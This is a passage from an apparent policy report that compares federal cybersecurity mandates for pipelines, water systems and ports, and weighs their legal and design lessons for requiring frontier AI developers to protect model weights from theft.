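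TSA saved time by skipping public comment on its July 2021 directive, but lost some later revising it. The directive caused what The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called a backlash from operators, and TSA had to give companies more flexibility. A comment period might have exposed the problems beforehand, but it would also have left pipelines without the specific measures for months or longer, just after criminals had shown how easily they could stop the fuel. TSA's choice looks right for a first response.

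The case for skipping public comment is weaker in the fifth year. Each renewal under the emergency power requires the Administrator to find that a directive is needed immediately, and it is odd to keep finding this about requirements that have hardly changed. DHS responds that the threat has continued, citing US intelligence assessments that China could disrupt oil and gas pipelines with cyberattacks and would consider doing so if it thought a major conflict was imminent. The continuing threat is a good reason to keep the requirements, but it does not explain why they still have to bypass the normal procedure. In 2024 the Board made renewal even easier by allowing TSA to extend an unchanged directive after recording why the extension was needed and notifying the Board.

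The process is also partly secret. Locke Lord's *Developments in Energy Pipeline Security* (2021) describes how TSA sent the first directive directly to the operators it had chosen, and the text became public later. The plans, incident reports and completed assessments are "sensitive security information", a legal category that restricts who may see them. The secrecy keeps useful details from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether TSA approves weak plans or whether pipelines have become harder to attack. TSA says it will not publish any of the information it collects under the second series, although it may use that information in anonymised warnings to other companies.

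### No comparable power over AI developers

No federal agency can issue a security directive of this kind to a frontier AI developer. TSA's power covers transportation security, which does not extend to a model on a server, even if a railroad uses it. The energy secretary's emergency orders are for the grid. Under a 2022 law, CISA has proposed a rule that would require an estimated 316,000 organisations in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents. Some AI developers might fall within the information technology sector. But the rule was not final in June 2026, and it would not require any particular defences.

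Congress would have to create the power, and it could copy the pipeline statute, which is short. The statute names one official who can act, states what that official must decide first, and sets a deadline for a second body to approve the action. An AI version would need to replace "transportation security" with something like protecting model weights from theft. Broad wording would be useful, since a law that covered only the copying of weight files might not apply to an intruder who tampered with a model.

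The first directive for AI developers could closely follow the one TSA issued in May 2021. Developers would report unauthorised access to their model weights within 24 hours, name a coordinator, and compare their defences with RAND's benchmarks. TSA requires coordinators to be US citizens eligible for a security clearance. This requirement would matter even more for AI because warnings about foreign intelligence services are often classified. None of these measures would require new hardware, so developers could start within days.

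TSA spends about 84 hours a year reviewing and inspecting each pipeline operator. An agency regulating AI developers would need far more time to judge a developer's defences against hackers working for the most capable states. It would also have to hire its experts before an emergency.

An emergency power over AI developers would also be easier to abuse than TSA's. With so few developers, an official could write a directive that looked general but mainly hurt one company, and that company would have no chance to object before it took effect. A board of cabinet members would offer little protection if the White House were hostile to the company. Congress could require prompt court review, or make every directive expire after a fixed period unless the agency had completed a permanent rule. But a directive could then expire before the permanent rule was ready. A two-year limit would have ended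 the first pipeline directive in May 2023, 18 months before TSA proposed a permanent rule.

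## Water systems: a requirement withdrawn after a court challenge

TSA issued its pipeline directives under a statute that allowed emergency orders. EPA had no similar statute for water systems. On 3 March 2023, it told the states that the inspection rules they already followed also covered cybersecurity. A federal court suspended this requirement four months later, and EPA withdrew it in October.

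### What EPA told the states to do

Nearly every state enforces the Safe Drinking Water Act, using some federal money. These states must inspect each public water system, usually every three to five years, in what is called a sanitary survey. Inspectors check the pumps, tanks and other equipment, and how staff operate them, to judge whether the system can supply safe water.

EPA's memorandum said that inspectors also had to evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that control pumps, valves and chemical dosing. If an inspector found a serious weakness, the state had to make the utility fix it. *Three states sue to block EPA from applying new cyber requirements* (Charlie Mitchell, 2023) quotes the states' court filing and reports their complaint about a six-page checklist and 16 new "significant deficiencies". A state that refused to cooperate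 could lose federal funding and control of its drinking water programme.

EPA's reading had some basis, because a pump controller is equipment and a hacker who can reach it over the internet can interfere with the water supply. But the rules on sanitary surveys were decades old, and nobody had enforced them this way before.

### Why EPA chose a memorandum

E&E News' *Federal cyber mandate looms for local water systems* (Northey and Vasquez, 2022) reports that the Biden administration asked Congress in 2021 to give EPA more power over water cybersecurity. Congress had not done so by August 2022, when an unnamed official told the reporters that EPA would release an "implementation memo" under its existing authority instead of issuing a new rule. Anne Neuberger, the White House's senior cyber official, called this a "creative approach". In the National Cybersecurity Strategy, published the day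 before the memorandum, the White House also urged agencies to use the powers they had.

A memorandum was also quicker than an ordinary rule, which could easily have taken years. Under US administrative law, legislative rules create new duties and normally have to go through notice and comment, while interpretive rules explain existing duties and can skip it. EPA called its memorandum interpretive, so it could publish first and take comments afterwards.

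It isn't always clear which kind of rule an agency has issued, so courts often ask whether the agency could have enforced the same duty the day before it published its interpretation. The memorandum would pass this test only if states were already required to inspect cybersecurity on 2 March 2023, and few states seem to have known of any such requirement.

### The challenge

The Republican-led states of Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa petitioned the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on 17 April. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), which together represent utilities of all sizes, joined the case on the states' side.

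The states argued that EPA had invented a duty and called it an interpretation. They pointed out that EPA's own 2019 guidance on sanitary surveys did not contain the words "cybersecurity" or "internet". EPA answered that the regulations already required inspectors to review a system's equipment and operation, which now depended on computers. The Supreme Court had held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency may change its interpretation of a regulation without notice and comment. That holding helped EPA only if the memorandum was an interpretation, and the administration's publicity made this harder to believe. In EPA's press release, Neuberger said the "new action requires water systems to implement adequate cybersecurity".

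The challengers also relied on America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018. According to Mitchell Williams' *Iowa Attorney Generals File Petition for Review in the Eighth Circuit*, a law firm's summary, the petition stressed that Congress had required cyber risk assessments only from community water systems serving more than 3,300 people. EPA's memorandum also covered smaller systems, which make up 93 percent of Iowa's systems, according to the state attorney general's press release, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Sues Biden Administration Over New Cybersecurity* (2023). The water associations inferred that Congress wanted EPA to help small systems rather than regulate them.

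EPA's position implied that the two laws had separate purposes, with larger utilities assessing themselves under the 2018 law and states inspecting all utilities under the older one. That reading is possible, but courts are often reluctant to find a broad duty in an old law when Congress has recently written a narrower one on the same subject. The administration's 2021 request for more power did not help EPA's case either. *State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule Tees Up Legality of Federal Policy* (2023), by the law firm Wiley, recounts the states' argument that no new statute supported the memorandum and that EPA "now claims it has had this authority all along".

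The states also raised practical objections. In their July brief, summarised in Regulatory Oversight's *EPA Cybersecurity Rule Challenged by States and Water Systems Associations* (2023), they argued that state inspectors lacked the expertise to evaluate cybersecurity and that an inspection every three to five years would miss new threats. EPA offered training and technical help, and it let states use an equivalent programme in place of the survey. The options included having a utility assess itself or bring in an outside assessor. That eased the shortage of skilled inspectors, but self-assessment had already worked badly for health records and defence contractors.

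The associations said that small systems had neither the money nor the staff to comply, and that the benefits would not justify the strain. EPA said its approach was flexible. It now offers utilities free cybersecurity assessments, but utilities would still have to pay to fix any problems found. A full rulemaking would normally have included an estimate of those costs, and small utilities could have disputed that estimate before the rule took effect.

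The associations also worried that state public-records laws would expose inspection results to anyone who asked, including hackers. EPA could not change those laws by memorandum. TSA avoids this problem because federal law restricts access to the security plans pipeline operators submit.

### A one-sentence order

The associations asked the court to suspend the memorandum during the case. The Eighth Circuit (2023) agreed on 12 July, 86 days after the states sued, in a single sentence that gave no reasons. A stay only suspends a rule until the judges decide the case, though The Record reported that the court had "struck down" this one. In *Court pauses Cybersecurity Rule for AWWA, NRWA water utility members* (2023), the associations said that the decision applied to their members nationwide. The order did not limit the stay to particular parties.

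Judges usually grant a stay only if they think the challengers have a good chance of winning and would suffer lasting harm in the meantime. So the order was a bad sign for EPA, but it does not show which argument persuaded the judges.

On 11 October, Radhika Fox, the head of EPA's water office, rescinded the memorandum "due to litigation" in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*. She did not concede that EPA had misread the law. EPA may have wanted to avoid a ruling that opponents could use against other agencies, since Wiley's lawyers had expected those agencies to watch the case closely. Because EPA withdrew the memorandum, the court never ruled on whether the agency had to use notice and comment, or on whether the Safe Drinking Water Act covers cybersecurity at all.

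### What water systems still have to do

The 2018 law remains in force. It requires each community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its risks, including those to its computers and automated controls, and to prepare an emergency response plan. The system must review both every five years and certify to EPA that it has done so. It doesn't send EPA the assessment, so EPA learns whether the work is adequate only if EPA inspects the system.

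EPA's inspections suggest that many certificates mean little. In a May 2024 enforcement alert, EPA said that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the law. Some had left whole sections out of their assessments or plans. Inspectors also found default passwords still in use and single logins shared by all staff. EPA may have picked systems it already suspected, so the national rate could be lower. The law also does not require a utility to meet any particular standard of protection once it has assessed its risks.

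EPA now encourages states to review cybersecurity voluntarily. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that EPA work out whether its legal powers were sufficient. David Hinchman, a director at the office, told a House subcommittee in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) that EPA had found that wastewater systems and small drinking water systems had no duty to assess their cyber risks, and that its powers to close these gaps were significantly limited. Opponents would surely quote this finding if EPA tried another reinterpretation.

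In November 2023, a month after the withdrawal, a group affiliated with Iran hacked several organisations, including a Pennsylvania water system whose workers had to stop pumping at one station and run the system by hand. The memorandum probably wouldn't have prevented this, since many systems would not have been inspected in the eight months between March and the attack. In April 2026, federal agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated groups were again targeting equipment that water systems commonly use.

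### The proposed water standards body

AWWA opposed the memorandum but supported regulation in another form. In October 2021, well before EPA acted, it had endorsed a system modelled on the electricity industry's, with a body like NERC for water. The day after the states sued, it again called for "a regulatory model, similar to that of the energy sector, with oversight from EPA". This model had clear attractions for utilities, which would help to write the rules and would not be judged by state inspectors with no training in cybersecurity.

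A House bill introduced in 2024 would have created such a body, the Water Risk and Resilience Organization. Its sponsor reintroduced it on 2 April 2025 as H.R. 2594, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex's *US Congress House Bill HB2594* (2025). In mid-2026 another tracker, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2594 (119th)* (2025), still listed it in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

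Congress has made more progress on funding. According to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026), a Senate committee unanimously approved a water bill with several cybersecurity measures in July 2026. The bill would open a $25 million-a-year resilience programme to cybersecurity projects, pay for training and require a report to Congress within three years. The Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies adds that it would support WaterISAC, the nonprofit that shares threat warnings among utilities. None of these provisions would set a mandatory security standard for utilities.

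Five years after a major industry association asked for binding standards, no law provides for them. NERC had a similar wait, which ended only after the 2003 blackout. Support from AI developers would make a security statute easier to pass, but the water bill suggests that industry support alone may not be enough.

### Why the same approach would be riskier for AI

The law has become less favourable to agencies since EPA withdrew its memorandum. For 40 years, under the doctrine of Chevron deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after Congress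 passed the law and has kept to it since, but a new reading of an old statute to cover AI security would meet neither condition.

Congress can still give an agency broad discretion after *Loper Bright*. If a statute authorises an official to set security requirements for AI developers, the courts would mainly check that the official stayed within the statute's limits and acted reasonably. Much of what EPA offered in 2023 was a reading of its own regulations, and *Loper Bright* does not directly govern how courts treat such readings. Courts can still defer if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous. But a regulation cannot give an agency more power than the underlying statute does, so EPA would eventually have had to defend its reading of the Safe Drinking Water Act as well.

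The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. The Court is more sceptical when the agency finds the power in an old and little-used provision, or when Congress has considered granting it and declined. The Court has set no fixed threshold for what counts as major. A duty to inspect passwords at water utilities might not have qualified. A rule deciding how the leading AI companies must store and run their models would be more vulnerable to challenge, although the government could argue that it was regulating only security, not AI development as a whole.

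The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, can act against unfair business practices, and has for years used this power against companies that fail to protect customers' data. It could claim that a developer with poorly protected model weights is also acting unfairly. But the statute applies only to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid. If a foreign state stole the weights, the harm might fall on the general public rather than on the developer's customers. The FTC would have to persuade a court that this counts as injury to consumers and that Congress meant the law to cover it.

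Putting such a rule through notice and comment would address the procedural complaint and let developers point out unworkable requirements. But it would not give the agency the authority it lacks, so the agency could spend two years on a careful rule and still lose in court on that ground.

EPA's opponents needed states and national associations to bring their case, because few small utilities could have afforded it. A frontier AI developer could pay for a lawsuit by itself, so it would take only one developer to challenge a rule. Some might hold back to protect their government contracts or because they wanted the rule to apply to their rivals. Others might sue, and a letter the Commerce Department sent under its export-control powers in 2026 has already led to a lawsuit.

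## The 2023 federal turn to mandatory rules and the retreat since 2025

EPA's water memorandum was part of a wider Biden administration plan, announced in March 2023, to set minimum cybersecurity requirements across critical infrastructure. Agencies spent the next two years trying to carry it out. The Trump administration has abandoned that goal, but several of the rules remain.

### The plan

The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) credited voluntary measures with "meaningful improvements" but blamed the lack of mandatory ones for "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes". Like Mitch and colleagues, it argued that a common minimum standard would make security spending less of a competitive disadvantage.

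President Obama supported bills for mandatory standards in 2011 and 2012, but Congress did not pass them. According to the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, no administration had called for such standards in a formal strategy before 2023. *White House Pivots on Cyber*, from the law firm Wiley, described the 2023 change as replacing carrots for voluntary compliance with regulatory sticks.

Agencies would start with the powers they already had. If an agency lacked the power to set minimum requirements, the Biden administration would ask Congress for it. The administration would also encourage states and independent regulators to use their own powers. It wanted rules that specified outcomes and drew on NIST's framework and CISA's performance goals. Regulators would reconcile overlapping rules and, where feasible, their audits, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director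 would lead this work. Unlike TSA with pipelines, the administration wanted to have all this in place "well before a crisis".

Agencies started with their existing powers, so they could act without waiting for Congress, but each sector's rules depended on what its old statutes allowed. Lawfare pointed out that the administration expected to need new powers for some sectors, such as food. The administration also wanted more power over cloud providers, which other sectors rely on and which store many developers' model weights. Congress passed no general law to fill these gaps.

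### The Coast Guard's rule for ports and ships

The plan worked best in shipping. Three days before President Trump took office in January 2025, the US Coast Guard published a final rule for US-flagged ships, port facilities and offshore platforms that already needed a security plan. The rule, *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025), requires owners to appoint a cybersecurity officer, hold two drills a year and submit a cybersecurity plan for approval. That plan must include 13 specified measures, such as multifactor authentication, automatic lockout after repeated failed logins and an inventory of everything connected to the network. The Coast Guard estimated the cost to industry and government at $1.2 billion, or about $139 million a year.

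The Coast Guard's legal position was much stronger than EPA's. A 2002 law let it demand security plans from ships and ports, and in 2018 Congress amended the law to require those plans to address cybersecurity risks. In 2020, the Coast Guard issued guidance interpreting its existing port regulations as covering cybersecurity. EPA tried something similar three years later, but the Coast Guard had a statute that mentioned cybersecurity.

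The Coast Guard also put its detailed requirements through notice and comment. It published a proposal in February 2024, took comments for three months and received 99 submissions. The final rule allows two years for the security assessment instead of the one year proposed, limits the search for vulnerabilities to critical systems and requires encryption only for sensitive data. TSA had to make this kind of adjustment a year after its pipeline directive took effect. The Coast Guard went from proposal to final rule in just under 11 months, so notice and comment does not always take years.

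The rule took effect on schedule on 16 July 2025, six months into Trump's term. The US Coast Guard's *Final Rule* (2025) requires owners to report serious incidents from that day, to train their staff by January 2026, and to appoint the officer, finish the assessment and submit the plan by 16 July 2027. The Coast Guard has since issued guidance that keeps the 2027 deadline, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Coast Guard Releases New Maritime Cybersecurity Compliance Guidance*. Nobody can say yet how much the rule has improved security, because the hardest work is still ahead.

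The Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule also leaves out most foreign ships. In August 2026, a Coast Guard and FBI team boarded a Liberian-flagged oil tanker bound for Texas after a suspected intrusion into its network, according to Mondaq's *Recent Cyber Incidents Underscore The Need For Maritime Cybersecurity Compliance*. The tanker did not need a cybersecurity plan under the rule, although the Coast Guard can detain a foreign ship or refuse it entry. A law on model weights would be easier to apply across borders as long as the leading developers are American companies, because Congress could make them responsible for their weights wherever they store them.

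### What survived

The Coast Guard's rule is one of several security mandates that the Trump administration has left in place.

| Sector | Federal action by January 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | FERC ordered internal network monitoring | FERC approved the standard in 2025 and ordered NERC to extend it |
| Ports and ships | Coast Guard issued a final rule | In force, with the main deadline in July 2027 |
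| Pipelines | TSA issued directives and proposed a permanent rule | TSA renewed the directives in 2025 but has not finished the rule |
| Incident reporting in all sectors | CISA proposed a rule | White House review began in October 2026 |
| Telecoms | The communications regulator reinterpreted an old law to cover network security | The regulator reversed itself in November 2025 |
| Water | EPA reinterpreted its inspection rules | EPA withdrew the memorandum in 2023 |

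The EPA gave up on its water requirements under Biden, after the court's stay, so they aren't part of the retreat since 2025. The telecoms regulator reversed course under Trump. Both agencies had relied on a new reading of an old law, which a later official could drop without rewriting a regulation. The grid standards and the Coast Guard's rule are based on specific statutes, and repealing the Coast Guard's rule would normally require another round of notice and comment. Six cases can't prove that the legal form decided the outcome. Other factors may have mattered, since FERC is formally independent of the White House and the Coast Guard presents its rule as part of Trump's effort to restore American "maritime dominance".

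The incident-reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022 has been delayed, but nobody has cancelled it. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, reports that CISA missed target dates in October 2025 and May 2026. It also missed a September target before sending the final text to the White House budget office on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. As proposed, the rule would give companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. An administration that dislikes regulation can delay or narrow such a rule, but it can't lawfully drop it unless Congress changes the statute.

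### The change of course

On 6 June 2025, Trump signed *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, the first major cybersecurity order of his second term. It amended an Obama order on sanctions against hackers and an order that Biden had signed four days before leaving office. It removed two subsections of Biden's order, which contained a plan to make companies that sell software to the government submit evidence to CISA that they had developed it securely. The order did not repeal any rule for infrastructure operators.

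Policy analysts in Washington disagreed about how much had changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes a move away from federal responsibility, in which some tasks passed to industry and others disappeared. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *New Cybersecurity Executive Order, Same Mission* stresses continuity. Both readings have some support. Trump kept federal work on secure software and on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, but removed one of the ways of making suppliers prove what they had done.

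Staff cuts have probably mattered more than the order. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. It enforces few mandates itself, but other regulators depend on its work. The Coast Guard used CISA's performance goals as the benchmark for its technical requirements, and CISA will have to process the reports filed under the new incident rule. In *Trump's Cyber Strategy Is a Strong Playbook*, McDowall and Montgomery (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies urged the administration to prioritize support for CISA and warned that cuts and hiring freezes had made it harder to place graduates of a federal cybersecurity scholarship in government jobs. An AI security regulator would need to recruit people like these graduates.

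The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March, rejects treating cyber defence as a "costly checklist that delays preparedness, action, and response" and promises to streamline regulation. It lists the grid, water utilities, hospitals and data centres among the infrastructure to be protected but does not call for minimum requirements in any of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) calls the approach to regulation one of the clearest departures from Biden's strategy. The new strategy also omits a 2023 proposal to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities.

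The strategy is only seven pages long, and Cybersecurity Dive found no details about how the government would carry it out. An action plan was supposed to accompany it, but the plan had not appeared five days after the strategy's release, when the Congressional Research Service published *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

### Duplication, cost and checklists

The administration's best argument is that the reporting rules duplicate one another. A company that owns both a pipeline and a marine terminal might have to report an attack on the pipeline to CISA within 24 hours, and an attack on the terminal to the FBI, CISA and the local Coast Guard commander. The new incident rule would add its own 72-hour deadline for both. Filling out forms in the first days after an attack takes staff away from removing the intruder.

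But Biden's officials had also promised to remove duplication, and agencies can do that fairly simply by coordinating mandates without abolishing them. Under the incident rule, a company could skip the report to CISA if it had reported to another agency that shares information with CISA. Sean Cairncross, Trump's National Cyber Director, told reporters that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Frontier AI developers also have fewer federal security rules to reconcile than a port or a pipeline does, so duplication is a weak objection to a first rule for them.

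Critics of checklists complain that companies end up working to satisfy auditors while attackers change their methods. In its *Statement on the Release of the Cyber Strategy for America*, the cable industry's association, NCTA, praised the administration for recognising this and said that companies needed agility to keep up with threats. The complaint is fair when applied to the most capable attackers, but less convincing for ordinary criminals, who often succeed because a company has skipped something basic. Colonial Pipeline's intruders, for example, got in through an account without multifactor authentication, which is near the top of most checklists.

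In a 2018 report that the Coast Guard quotes, Trump's Council of Economic Advisers said that companies tend to underinvest in security and that regulators often have to correct this with penalties and incentives. The 2026 strategy does not address that argument. Its main response to cyberattacks is to disrupt hackers before they reach American networks, partly by giving private companies incentives to help.

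The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China* questions whether the government has enough cyber forces for an offensive approach, since military operations in Iran and elsewhere also need them. It also doubts that this approach would do much to reduce the threat from a country as capable as China. Punishing a thief also doesn't recover stolen model weights. A government can seize a criminal's servers and recover a ransom, but a foreign state that has copied a file can keep as many copies as it likes.

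### The same choice for AI

In the 2026 strategy, the administration promised to secure the "data, infrastructure, and models that underpin U.S. leadership in AI". The strategy included no requirements for developers. Three months later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Davis Wright Tremaine called a "marked change" from his largely hands-off approach to AI. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because, he said, he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

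The order responds to models that are good at finding flaws in software. If the government and infrastructure companies can use such a model before its general release, they can repair some of those flaws before attackers find them. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains the procedure, which officials had until 1 August to design. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

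A theft of the weights during this period would defeat the purpose, because the thief would have the model before the defenders had finished their repairs. The order provides for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections only for the access that developers give the government. These protections seem meant mainly to reassure developers that officials won't leak their models. Developers can still decide for themselves how to protect their weights the rest of the time.

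The order's one coercive element is aimed at hackers. It directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing criminal law, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). For developers, the order expressly rules out reading the framework as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

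This disclaimer concerns only permission to develop or release a model, and it limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. It would not stop an agency from requiring better protection for model weights under another law. It does show that the White House had considered how people might read the order and did not want them to see it as the start of a licensing regime.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. An outside auditor is an improvement on self-assessment, but "internal controls" could mean SL2 at one company and SL4 at another.

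The accord is also legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. That person could embarrass a company that failed its audit but could not fine it or stop it from training models. To do more, the administration would have to use powers it holds for other reasons, such as export controls and its choice of contractors.

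## Listing controls or setting outcomes: which kind of rule suits model weights

A security mandate for AI developers would have to be written so that an inspector could apply it. It could be prescriptive, specifying the controls a company must install, or performance-based, specifying the result and letting the company choose the method. Either kind can also be risk-informed, meaning that companies must do more if a failure at their site would cause more harm.

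Regulators often both list controls and set outcomes. The payment-card standard lists detailed controls, but a merchant that cannot install one of them may use another that it can show meets the same objective. Detailed lists suit that industry because merchants and banks all handle the same kind of data. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed federal rules on handling classified information were easy to follow because they left little room for interpretation. Other interviewees found prescriptive rules too rigid.

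### Two versions of the pipeline directive

TSA wrote both kinds of rule for the same pipelines within a year. It sent its July 2021 directive directly to the operators it had designated as critical and restricted public disclosure of the text (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). The most detailed public comparison is Dragos' *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Pipeline Security Directives* (2022), which sets the July 2022 replacement beside a slightly revised edition of the 2021 directive, numbered 2021-02B.

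| Subject | Earlier directive (2021-02B) | July 2022 replacement (2021-02C) |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Reset all of them, including those on industrial controllers | Set a schedule for resets, and document other protection for equipment left out of it |
| Multifactor authentication | Follow a named NIST standard | Use it, or other controls that reduce the risk as much |
| Software updates on business systems | Install within 15 days for the worst known flaws and 30 days for the rest | Set a timetable based on risk, giving priority to flaws that hackers already exploit |
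| Malicious software | Run antivirus scans every week | Block unauthorised code from running |
| Shared accounts | Change the password within seven days of a user leaving the company | Make sure that people who no longer need access do not know the password |
| Links between business and control networks | Remove all shared login systems | Review such links on a schedule |
| Outside review | Have an independent party review the network design every year | Review the design every two years, with no independent party required |

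The replacement set four outcomes (TSA, 2022). A pipeline's control systems must be able to keep running safely if hackers compromise the business network, and vice versa. Operators must keep unauthorised people out of critical systems, detect and correct threats, and reduce the risk from unpatched software.

These outcomes still came with some specific requirements. For example, operators had to block traffic to and from known malicious internet addresses. The rules for responding to an incident hardly changed, and at least one requirement became stricter. The earlier directive let operators explain in writing why automated incident response did not suit their systems, but Dragos notes that the replacement removed this option.

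### Why operators objected

TSA applied ordinary office security to the machines that run pumps and valves, and gave pipeline operators 120 days to reset the passwords on all their control equipment. According to Dragos, many of these devices could not support a reset, and attempting one could disrupt the pipeline or make it unsafe. Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022) reports the same difficulty with multifactor authentication on embedded equipment.

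The deadlines caused problems even where the technology did not. Operators test changes to control systems carefully and often make them only during planned shutdowns, which are not scheduled around a regulator's deadlines. The companies ranged in size from a dozen employees to thousands. Disclosure restrictions also limited what operators could show the contractors and vendors whose help they needed to comply.

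TSA responded by letting each operator propose its own measures and timetable in a plan. Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results-based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022) explains that operators had until 25 October 2022 to submit these plans, and that most of the old measures remained binding until TSA approved the plans. TSA had no deadline for approving them. A practitioner told SecurityWeek that companies therefore had to keep spending time and money on the old requirements while they waited.

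Lawyers and security consultants welcomed the change, but they advise the companies that had complained, and Dragos also sells those companies security products. The rewrite made the rule harder for TSA to enforce. An inspector needs only two dates to check a 15-day deadline, but with a timetable "based on risk", TSA must first judge whether the operator has ranked its risks sensibly. Dropping the independent annual review looks like the most doubtful concession, since the review had little to do with old equipment, though the replacement does require operators to include further assessments, such as simulated attacks. TSA has kept the outcome-based structure since then, including in the version summarised in Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025).

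Frontier AI developers could make only some of the same objections. Their equipment is mostly new, and multifactor authentication is unlikely to endanger anyone. But a training run can last for months, and developers would resist a deadline that forced them to stop one for an update. Secrecy could also cause the same trouble it did for pipelines. If the government classified parts of an AI security rule, developers would need permission to discuss those parts with the cloud providers and chipmakers whose equipment they use.

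### Eighteen standards for chemical plants

Congress chose performance standards for chemical plants from the start. Under the law, the Department of Homeland Security could reject a plant's security plan for failing to meet the standards, but not for lacking a particular measure. The 18 standards, which lapsed in 2023, covered areas such as perimeters, theft, sabotage and computer systems.

Mitch and colleagues illustrate the advantage of setting outcomes with a university building that holds dangerous chemicals for research. A rule requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, but locks and access checks at the building would achieve the same result. The programme was also risk-informed, because it applied only to sites holding more than a set quantity of certain chemicals. For AI, a threshold based on computing power would be cruder, because nobody can tell what a model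 can do from the amount of computing used to train it, while chemists know how toxic a tonne of chlorine is.

The disadvantage of outcome-based rules is that officials have to read every company's security plan and decide whether it is good enough. Two reviewers may disagree, and a company that wants to spend little can argue that a minimal plan is enough. Small companies may also lack the expertise to write a plan, as many small health care providers found when they tried to complete the risk assessments that HIPAA requires. An AI regulator would have few enough plans to spend weeks on each, and the developers could easily afford to write them. Reviewers would still disagree, probably more than in other sectors, because AI has so few settled practices.

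### Naming the attacker

A requirement that defences be "good enough" means little unless everyone knows what they have to withstand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, deals with this by describing the attacker in its regulations, in what it calls the design basis threat. Section 73.1 describes a group of attackers who have military skills and are willing to die. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb and help from an employee, and they may attack the plant's computers. The NRC does not publish the finer details, such as the size of the group.

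Nuclear power plants must show that they can defend against an attack. At least once every three years, mock attackers raid each plant and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates how the guards respond. A plant's owner cannot pass this test just by showing that the fence is tall enough. A 2025 executive order told the NRC to revise its security rules, so some of these details may change.

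The design basis threat also limits what the company has to do. Under section 50.13 of the same regulations, a reactor's owner does not have to design it to withstand an attack by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government, and defending against such an attack is the government's job. The most worrying thieves of model weights are foreign governments, so a rule that required AI developers to defend against them would give developers a duty that reactor owners do not have.

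This objection is not decisive. The armed forces can defend a reactor against bombers, but no government agency shields a private company's servers from foreign hackers, and only the company can redesign its own network. The rule would, however, have to state where the developer's duty ends. RAND's security levels are already defined by the attackers they should stop, so Congress could, for example, require protection up to SL4 and make an intelligence agency responsible for helping developers against anything beyond it.

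### What a regulator can measure

A regulator can tell when some kinds of security fail. If hackers switch off a substation, customers lose power and the utility has to explain why. But a thief who copies a model leaves the original file in place and the developer's service keeps running, so the developer may never find out.

Mitch and colleagues give an example of an outcome standard for AI, under which developers would have to prevent sophisticated state hackers from reaching, copying or altering their weights. This states the purpose well, but an inspector could not check it directly, because a year without a known theft could mean either that the defences worked or that a theft went unnoticed. Fining developers for every theft they discovered would also discourage them from looking for thefts.

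An outcome rule therefore needs a proxy, something measurable that tends to go with the result. The obvious one is a red-team exercise, in which hired specialists try to steal the weights and report how far they got. Mitch and colleagues also propose that developers report each quarter how quickly they detect and respond to incidents, but that figure leaves out every intrusion the developer missed. A test attack gives a better measure, because the testers know exactly when it began and whether anyone noticed.

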